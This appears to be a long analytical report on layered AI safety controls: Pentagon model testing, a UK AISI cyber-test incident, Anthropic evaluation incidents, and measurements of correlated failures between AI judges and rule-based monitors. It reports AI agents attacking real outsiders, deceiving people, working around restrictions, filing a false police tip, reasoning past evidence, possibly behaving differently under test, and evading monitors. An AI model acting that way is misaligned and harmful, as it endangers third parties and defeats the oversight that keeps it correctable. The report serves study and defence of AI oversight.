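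Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly made the same objection. He wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google's spokesperson replied that the company remains committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The reply did not identify anything that would enforce this position.

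The reported arrangement does have one advantage over Claude Gov. If the Department has to ask Google to change a filter, Google knows about each change and can record it. At Institute, managers had no reliable way to find out which interlocks were off. The arrangement would come closer to a managed bypass if the Department had to give a reason and an end date with each request, and if Google could refuse.

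### What the Department's own tests add

The Department and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before the Department uses it. According to the district court, testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests and only responds to feedback. The Department then decides whether to use the model.

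The Department's tests are an independent layer against the developer's mistakes. The Department chooses the prompts and Anthropic has never seen them, so Anthropic cannot train the model to pass. Deployed Claude models do not change, so the results remain valid until the next version arrives. The tests could reveal that a model refuses lawful orders, the failure that most worried the appeals court, or that it performs badly at the tasks Anthropic considered too dangerous.

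These tests are less likely to catch rare failures. If testers send 3,000 typical prompts and see no failure, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000. With 100,000 similar requests a month, that still allows up to about 100 failures. A deliberately hidden fault would be even harder to find, because it might appear only after a specific phrase that no tester thinks to try.

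Lin relied heavily on the tests because the government offered no evidence that they were inadequate. That was a sound reason to rule against the government, which had to justify its decision, but the lack of evidence does not prove that the tests would catch sabotage. The appeals court's concern about new versions is more reasonable than the Department's original claim about a shut-off. The Department could reduce the risk by keeping the previous model available and giving the new one low-stakes work first.

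OpenAI's filters would need a different procedure. A filter that changes every week can respond to new tricks, but the Department's test results from last month may no longer apply. OpenAI could notify the Department of each routine update and let it rerun a fixed set of lawful requests before the update reaches urgent military work. The Department would learn whether the filter had started to block something it needs, without gaining the power to remove the filter.

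None of these tests protects the public from misuse by the Department, because the Department would be checking its own conduct. Even a perfect result shows only that the model does what the Department asks.

### Keeping a check that neither side can switch off

The Department needs to be sure that a safeguard will not fail it in combat, and a developer needs to know whether its limits hold. Both could get most of what they want if they agreed in advance on what happens when a filter flags a request.

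The filter could record urgent requests, such as those for defending a ship against missiles, and let them through. It could block slower work, such as searching large collections of personal data, until a cleared reviewer approves it. Surveillance of a population takes days or weeks to organise, so an hour's delay would rarely do serious damage. An officer could override a block in an emergency, but the override would expire and someone outside the officer's chain of command would see the record.

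Claude Gov already had part of this system, because its monitor scored every prompt. Anthropic could not read the scores, and the Department had good reason to keep a company away from classified operations. The Department's inspector general or congressional committee staff, with the necessary clearance, could instead read the scores and look for patterns that suggest a forbidden use. This would provide a way to detect violations of the two bans without giving Anthropic any power over operations.

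Congress could also write the limits into law. The Department could then not avoid them by changing suppliers, and a company could not drop them to win a contract. Axios reported that Congress was far from passing such a law when Google signed its agreement, although advocates hoped to add safeguards to the annual defence bill.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, which would give the person who approves an attack at least a few seconds to consider it. Without that time, the group argues, the operator becomes a rubber stamp. The rule would not guarantee that the operator pays attention. Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but the operator was looking down for most of that time.

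## A UK government test run with safeguards off and internet access on

The Pentagon tested how well Claude did its job. Other government testers want to know how much damage a model could do, so they ask the developer to switch safeguards off. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well AI models can hack, with the developers' cyber safeguards off and internet access on. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, went outside the exercise and tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into a real open-source software project by deceiving people.

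The models' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* reports 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

### Why a tester wants the safeguards off

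A developer's cyber classifiers block activity that looks like hacking. If a model fails to break into a network while the classifiers are on, the tester can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or the classifiers stopped it. Suppose a model could complete 60% of the attacks in a test, and the classifiers stop nine in ten of those. The model would score 6%, the same as a much weaker model tested without classifiers.

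The hidden 54 points matter because attackers may get past the classifier, or steal the weights and run the model without it, and the developer may leave it off for some customers. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and ships it without the classifiers built into Fable 5. AISI is right that its test conditions do not reflect how the public gets these models, but running without those classifiers is normal for Mythos 5's invited customers.

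As a trusted testing partner, AISI had permission to disable the classifiers. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety lab Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

Each choice was defensible, but together they removed both the filter on the model's actions and the limits on where it could act. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

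UK AISI also had some warning. Shortly before the incident, it published a study of cheating in its tests that listed attacks on systems other than the target among the common behaviours.

### The layers that remained

| Layer | Who controlled it | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Anthropic | Failed in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs |
| Isolation from AISI's other systems | AISI | Held; no agent tried to break out |
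| Limits on internet use | AISI | Left open on purpose |
| Instructions to the agent | AISI | Did not specifically forbid acting on the internet or deceiving people |
| Security monitoring | AISI | Raised the alarm about three days after the activity began |
| Caution by outsiders | Nobody involved in the test | The project's maintainer refused the code |

Safety training does not count as a layer here because its failure started the event. The isolation worked, but it protected only AISI's own computers. No technical control stood between a misbehaving agent and strangers on the internet, so the outcome depended on people who did not know they were part of a test. They included the maintainer and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it only inside a secure, isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases.

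In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. Correct prompts would probably have reduced the number of attempts, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

Earlier runs also influenced later ones. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions that later agents found and used. Nine failures in 43 runs is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would fail this way without traces of earlier runs.

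### Three days to detect, one hour to stop

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began checking within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July.

AISI responded quickly, but the alert was partly luck, because the monitoring covered AISI's systems in general and did not track what the agents were doing. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, it would not have triggered this alert, and AISI might have learned of the attack from the maintainer or by reading the transcripts later.

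AISI says it investigated and found no evidence that the agents caused real-world harm, though some of their actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. It worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. iTnews reported that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour.

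### Telling the model that its target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. That could have been an honest mistake, since hacking exercises often include invented people and companies. If so, better information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. On a long task, software periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary so that the agent can keep working. The team took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise and that the internet was real, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and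 the limits of the task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs, counting those in which it only prepared the next step.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the team also added a section telling the model not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The ban might work better in the prompt, where a deployer would normally put it, and every test of this kind should include a ban. But a layer that may fail one time in eight is too weak to be the last protection for third parties.

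The gap between the model's answers and its actions matters to anyone who relies on safety training. A deployer could ask a model whether some action is acceptable, get the right answer every time, and still learn little about what it will do forty steps into a difficult task. Changing suppliers may not help, because six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm someone. But the result depends partly on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, all from Anthropic.

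Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. It often took signs that the maintainer used AI programming tools as proof that the maintainer was an AI. In 12% of its answers, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was artificial. All the clearly invalid arguments the team found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The team suspects that training rewarded this reasoning because it helped models complete tasks, but had no access to the training records that could confirm this.

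Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In an earlier incident during one of Anthropic's own tests, the company's monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look justified. The safety training and the monitor would then both fail because of the same mistaken belief. Other transcripts contain little reasoning for such a monitor to assess. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. AISI's Tor alert avoided both problems because it depended only on where the traffic went.

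### Whether newer models are safer

The same team ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
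| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because a model that stops because of obstacles may go ahead when there are fewer. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, the model's reasoning included the claim that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may behave differently when its reasoning treats the results as real, although the attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way.

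Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but were also more likely to suspect they were in a safety test. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better training.

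The question is still open for Anthropic's latest models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's investigators linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. Without that estimate, a deployer can't use a low failure rate from testing as the probability of failure on demand in ordinary use.

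### Anthropic's own tests and the live web

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that three of its models had compromised the systems of three outside organisations during tests that were accidentally connected to the internet. AISI had connected its own test deliberately. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the accident to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. As in AISI's test, the models had no cyber safeguards. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, which makes their behaviour easier to excuse than Mythos 5's in AISI's replay.

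Anthropic found those cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some runs that also had internet access. One of the missed runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company identified only after finding the missing transcripts in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One partner had built all four evaluations, so a single misunderstanding about the network could undermine many tests at once.

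On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Fortune reported that in one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

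Some of these cases happened during ordinary internal work rather than in hacking tests, so a company that adds strict controls only to its dangerous evaluations would miss them. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, but ordinary internal work still needs separate controls.

### The missing compensating measure

Switching off the classifiers was authorised and had a clear purpose, but AISI put nothing in their place that could stop an agent from attacking outsiders. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in the tests by AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Hobbhahn also said purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

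Running the classifiers in a mode that only labels activity would not have replaced the lost protection. They look for hacking, which was the assigned task, so they would have constantly flagged permitted work. The test needed a control that could distinguish permitted targets from all others. A network control can do this with a list of allowed addresses, regardless of whether the model identifies its targets correctly. Real-time monitoring is a second safeguard, for actions the list fails to prevent.

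Both organisations have moved in this direction:

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Staff must justify it each time; finer controls inside the simulated networks | Suspended for all internal evaluations |
| Monitoring during a run | Building a system that can flag or block actions outside the task | A classifier blocks suspected escapes or unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person |
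| Other changes | Checks that the intended solution works | Wider searches of past transcripts |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) rightly adds the design rule that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

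*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's new classifier. It would have helped most in Anthropic's own accidents, where any internet access was a sign of trouble. AISI expected internet access in its test, so flagging all access would not have worked there. A tester who keeps the internet on needs a rule about what the agent may do there.

Cutting off the internet completely is safer, but a model that can't look up documentation or download a tool may score below what a real attacker could achieve with it. Switching off the classifiers was meant to avoid that same error. Testers can recover much of the difference by copying the tools and documentation to a server inside the test network. If they allow live sites, they need to control what the agent can do on each site as well as which sites it can reach. GitHub, for example, is a normal place to download tools,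 but it also hosted the project that Mythos 5 attacked. The network could let an agent read and download from GitHub but block it from creating accounts, posting messages or submitting code.

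## Do stacked AI checks fail independently? What the measurements show

A network rule that stops an agent from posting on GitHub still works when the agent's safety training has failed. Many deployers instead add a second AI model to check the first, and the benefit depends on how often both models miss the same cases. Most of the earlier calculations assumed a figure for that overlap, but researchers have measured it, first in ordinary software and more recently in AI. In the most direct test, two AI judges protected only a little better than one, while a judge combined with a list of fixed rules came close, on familiar tasks, to the protection expected if the two failed independently.

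### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. The versions ran side by side and a majority vote decided the output, so a mistake in one version did no harm if the others were right. Airbus's A310 ran two separate programs to control its wing flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed. The predicted gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

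Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each got a different set, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them. All 27 then ran on the same million random cases, and the researchers compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

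Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 joint failures, give or take a couple of dozen.

Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson examined appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain these faults. In one example, more than one student forgot a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another failed.

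Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small problem and did not claim that running several versions is useless. Supporters of the method still criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing the experiment.

### How difficult cases defeat separate checks

Two programmers who never meet can make the same mistake because the same part of the job is hard for both. Knight and Leveson asked their students which parts had caused the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically in 1985 that shared difficulty is enough to stop programs from failing independently, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains.

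Suppose two checks examine the same case, and neither affects the other. Let a be the chance that the first check misses that case and b the chance that the second does. Both chances vary from case to case. Averaged over all cases:

joint miss rate = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one check also tend to be hard for the other. It is zero if all cases are equally hard for at least one check.

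For example, two checks might each miss 10% of 1,000 dangerous requests. In the second and third rows of the table, each check misses 55% of its 100 hard requests and 5% of the other 900.

| Hard requests | Requests that get past both checks |
|---|---|
| None; every request is equally hard | 10 |
| The same 100 for both checks | about 33 |
| A different 100 for each check | about 8 |

Even if the checks in the second row share no code, data or supplier, more than three times as many requests get through as independence would predict. In the third row, fewer get through than independence would predict. Littlewood and Miller showed that deliberately using different methods can in principle achieve this. A deployer therefore wants a second check that tends to fail on different cases from the first, and buying it from a different company doesn't guarantee that.

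### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. Each of 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced one program. The 48 programs that passed 200 tests were then run on the same million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

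Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle.

Faulty programs often failed on exactly the same inputs even when they were in different programming languages or came from different agent systems. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, and the failures matched exactly in 81 of them (55%). They also matched exactly in 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems (55%), compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65%).

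Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a trio deciding by majority failed 131 times. But much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. After passing the first 200 tests, the programs from one agent system, OpenAI's Codex, had no failures, so choosing that supplier would have worked at least as well as any vote.

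A block from any one AI safety layer is usually enough to stop a case, so the relevant measure is how often all the layers miss the same one.

### A rule layer and four AI judges

In October 2026, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reported such a measurement for checks on AI agents. An agent with access to the right tools can delete a database with a single command, so some deployers check each action before it runs. The test used 1,119 written examples of agent actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. Each example was labelled with the correct verdict.

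Five checks examined every action. One was a rule layer, a list of 174 text patterns that ordinary software compares with the wording of the action. The other four were judge models: GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each check could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it to a person for review.

| Pair of checks | Miss rate of each alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses in the test |
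|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The two judges each missed 59 dangerous actions, including 29 that both missed. The second judge caught almost 90% of dangerous actions overall, but only about half of those the first judge missed. That overlap corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.46, well above the worst score in Humphreys's method for hardware.

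### Multiplication-equivalent layers

The test also expressed each stack as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of fully independent layers that would produce the joint miss rate in the test, if each had the average miss rate of the real layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(average miss rate)

The average here is the geometric mean, which for two layers is the square root of the product of their miss rates. Both judges missed 10.5%, so their average is also 10.5%:

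ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 = (−2.96) ÷ (−2.25) ≈ 1.3

A deployer who uses two judges gets the protection of about 1.3 independent ones. The rule layer and the judge have an average miss rate of 11.9%, and together they give the protection of about 2.1 independent checks. The excess over 2 means little because the estimate rests on only seven joint misses.

Two equally accurate layers that always fail together score exactly 1. The minimum score is higher when their accuracy differs, so a bad layer can appear independent. The test included a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 86% of dangerous actions. Combined with a judge, this list would score at least 1.8 even if it missed every dangerous action that the judge missed. A supplier that quotes the score should also quote the minimum.

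The next table uses a stricter count, in which sending an action to a person doesn't count as stopping it.

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Dangerous actions that got past every layer, of 560 |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.2 to 1.4 | 27 to 53 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 19 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.9 to 2.1 | 7 to 14 |
| Rule layer and four judges | 2.8 | 2 |

By this count, the rule layer plus any one judge let through fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together. Matching text patterns also takes far less compute than running three more models.

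### Why a more accurate check can add nothing

Suppliers usually report how accurate a check is when it works alone. The same test examined whether that figure predicts how much the check adds to a stack. For each of the four possible trios of judges, it listed the dangerous actions the trio missed and counted how many another layer would catch, then added up the counts for all four trios.

| Addition to three judges | Its miss rate alone | Extra catches over the four trios |
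|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud-security patterns | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The extra patterns cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but added no overall protection, because the judges already caught everything the new patterns caught. A supplier could truthfully advertise the improvement, but a customer who already had three judges would be no better protected. The crude list was almost useless alone but caught a few actions that the judges missed.

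Using judges from different companies helped little, and much less than changing the method of checking. On the stricter count, pairs of Claude models were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude model was worth 1.34 to 1.44. A fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, examined 431 of the dangerous actions. Its pairings with the other four were worth 1.26 to 1.34, about the same as pairs of Claude models.

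The rule layer did well partly because it suited the test. Its developers had tuned the rules on one of the three collections of test actions and added missing rules after seeing failures in another. The third collection covered cloud accounts and software infrastructure, which the standard rules were not meant for. The rule layer missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in that collection. A layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two failed independently.

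The layers did even worse on another team's collection of 558 risky commands. The rule layer missed 77% of them, and each judge missed at least 60%. The overlap between the rule layer's misses and each judge's was about halfway between complete overlap and the level expected if they failed independently. A deployer can't assume that a general list of patterns it buys will work as a full second layer. It has to write rules for the tools and data its own agent uses, then test them on examples the rule writers have not seen.

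### When "send to a human" counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, far more than any other check. It was easily the most accurate judge if those referrals count as catches, with a miss rate of 1.4%, but its miss rate rises to 9.8%, much like the others, if they count as misses. Counting referrals as catches instead of misses reversed five conclusions in the test, each time in favor of the judge that referred more actions.

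Whether a referral counts as a miss depends on what happens next. If no one reads the queue and the software eventually lets the action run, the referral is a miss. If someone does review it, the outcome depends on how often reviewers decide correctly. If they wrongly approved one in five dangerous actions, about 9 of GPT-5.5's 47 referrals would go through. Together with the 8 actions it missed outright, that would give a total miss rate of about 3%.

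When two companies share the work, a developer might count referrals as catches because it expects the deployer to provide a reviewer, much as OpenAI expected FoloToy to provide protection suited to children. If the deployer has no reviewer, nobody checks those referrals, and the published miss rate doesn't apply to the deployed system.

### How far the result reaches

The dangerous actions were fixed examples that nobody had rewritten to get past the checks. Attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting to them, so these figures are closer to a best case for a product under attack. Someone who knows the text patterns can often write a command that matches none of them, then concentrate on deceiving the judge.

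The test found no clear link between the rule layer's misses and the judges' misses, but it did not establish that the two are independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* set limits in advance for how close to independence the results had to be, and the results did not meet them. Most pairs had too few joint misses to decide. For instance, when GPT-5.5 missed an action, the odds that the rule layer also missed it could have been anywhere from a third to ten times the usual odds.

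Why the judges miss so many of the same actions is also unclear. Depending on the estimation method, shared difficulty (some actions are harder for every judge to catch) explained between 32% and 62% of the joint misses beyond the number that independence predicts. Similar training might explain the rest, but the data cannot show that. Adding a judge with different training might fix misses caused by similar training, but an action that looks harmless to any reader needs a check that uses other information, such as which database the agent has permission to change.

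### Whether better models share more errors

Similar overlap appears when models answer questions instead of checking actions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Chance would produce a match a third of the time, because each question had three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more correlated as models improve.

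Better models can still make a safer stack. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Suppose two weak checks each miss 20% of dangerous requests and share 40% of their misses, so 8% get past both. Two better checks each miss 5% and share 80% of their misses, so 4% get past both. The better stack lets through half as many dangerous requests, but its second check stops only 20% of those that get past the first, compared with 60% in the weaker stack. So as models improve, adding another one removes a smaller share of the remaining risk.

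Three other studies found large overlaps in quite different work:

- **Law.** *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model knew the answer to 98.4%.
- **Judging.** In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judge models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, where independence predicts less than one.
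- **Forecasting.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their average correlation was 0.77, whereas the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Some overlap in models' errors comes from the format of the test. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that their overall skill didn't explain. The largest was a tendency to choose certain answer letters, and it depended mostly on one small model. Two models that both tend to choose option C will often give the same wrong answer without having learned the same falsehood.

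A bias towards answering "yes" can also make models share errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models whether claims were true. Both models accepted the same false claim 30% of the time, but this fell to about 13% after the researchers raised the threshold for a "yes". A deployer whose two filters both lean towards "allow" could reduce their joint misses by raising the threshold for "allow", but this would cause more false alarms.

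Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether combining different model families helps. They trained simple classifiers to read the internal activity of each of 15 models from five families. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type, the share of false claims that both models accepted was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

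The formula for two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of r shows why the gain is small:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If both layers miss 10%, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the model from the other family misses 15%, the joint rate is 4.3% and the gain is lost. So accuracy matters too, even though the cloud-security patterns showed that an improvement doesn't help when it covers only cases that the other layers already catch.

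With three or more layers, even complete data on every pair can't show whether all the layers fail independently. Suppose three layers each miss 100 of 1,000 cases, and each pair has ten joint misses, as independence would predict. Full independence would also predict one case that all three miss. But the actual number could be ten, if every pair misses the same ten cases, or zero, if each pair misses different ones.

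*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, whereas a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure represents only 17 problems, so it is uncertain. Still, a deployer with three or more layers should test them all together.

### Alignment methods with the same weak points

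A developer may also use several methods to make the model itself safe, and those methods can fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three inexpensive methods shared almost all of these conditions:

- training on people's ratings of the model's answers
- training on another AI's ratings
- training a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor

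All three methods assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one, and all three could fail if a model learned early in its training to pretend to be safe. The first could also fail if a model became too capable for people to judge its answers, and the other two could fail if abilities jumped suddenly from one model to the next. Because all three methods start from the same kind of model and adjust it in similar ways, using them together may provide little more protection than using one.

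Two other methods complement each other better. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. This could expose a model that is only pretending to be safe, but it fails if the AIs cooperate to deceive the judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty and change it. Cooperation between AIs does not affect this method, but a model that learned to deceive early on might defeat it. Both methods could still fail if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations.

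Only one of the seven methods seemed to avoid that last weakness. Scientist AI, a proposed system, would explain and predict but not act. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong reason not to choose them.

Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by argument and call them exploratory. The analysis gives no miss rates, and choosing different failure conditions could lead to different conclusions. It also covers only ways of training or altering a model, not filters or monitoring. A deployer can still use it to question a developer that lists several training methods as separate layers. The developer should be able to name a condition in which one method would fail and another would work.

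### What a developer and a deployer would have to share

None of these studies tested one company's safety training together with another company's filter in a working product. To do that, the two companies would have to compare results case by case. If each reports a 10% miss rate on the same 1,000 requests, anywhere from 0 to 100 of those requests could get past both.

Ordinary logs can't settle it. Once one layer blocks a request, the later layers never see it, so nobody learns whether they would have caught it. The companies need a separate test:

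1. Agree on a set of dangerous cases that covers the deployer's languages, tools and type of work. Neither company should have used the cases to tune its layer.
2. Run every layer on every case. The developer has to let its model answer with the filters off, or report the verdict of each layer separately. If the test involves an agent, it needs a network from which the agent can't reach outsiders.
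3. Record whether each layer stopped each case, along with the filter settings and the exact version of the model that responded.
4. Settle in advance whether sending a case to a person counts as stopping it.
5. Match the results by case number and count the joint misses.

For the two judges with 10.5% miss rates, the matched results look like this:

| | Second judge stopped it | Second judge missed it |
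|---|---|---|
| First judge stopped it | 471 | 30 |
| First judge missed it | 30 | 29 |

If the checks failed independently, the bottom right corner would be about 6 (59 × 59 ÷ 560). In the test it was 29, which is 4.7 times as many. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a similar ratio for measuring whether an AI that checks software is independent of the AI that wrote it. A ratio of 1 means they are independent, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together.

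The companies also have to keep clues out of the test cases. In the October 2026 test, the judges normally received an action without its written description, because the description often named the threat. When the DeepSeek judge also received the descriptions, its misses on the cloud collection fell from five to none.

Recording model versions is just as important. One of the Claude judges was supposed to be Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches of cases. In 36 of those batches, the change was visible only in the log. The older version answered most of the dangerous cases in the unfamiliar cloud collection, so an average over all the batches would have hidden where the change mattered most.

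A new version can also change the results a great deal. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 76 of the 379 harmless ones. Sonnet 5 missed 95 and wrongly flagged 4. The overlap between judges remained high whichever versions the test used. But a product's joint miss rate is out of date as soon as either company changes its layer, so each has to tell the other about changes and repeat the test.

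The two companies can find the overlap by sharing only a case number and a verdict for each test case, so neither has to reveal its model's weights, its filter rules or its customers' data. If some test cases are too dangerous to share, such as detailed questions about pathogens, an outside tester that both companies trust could keep the cases, run both layers and return only the counts.

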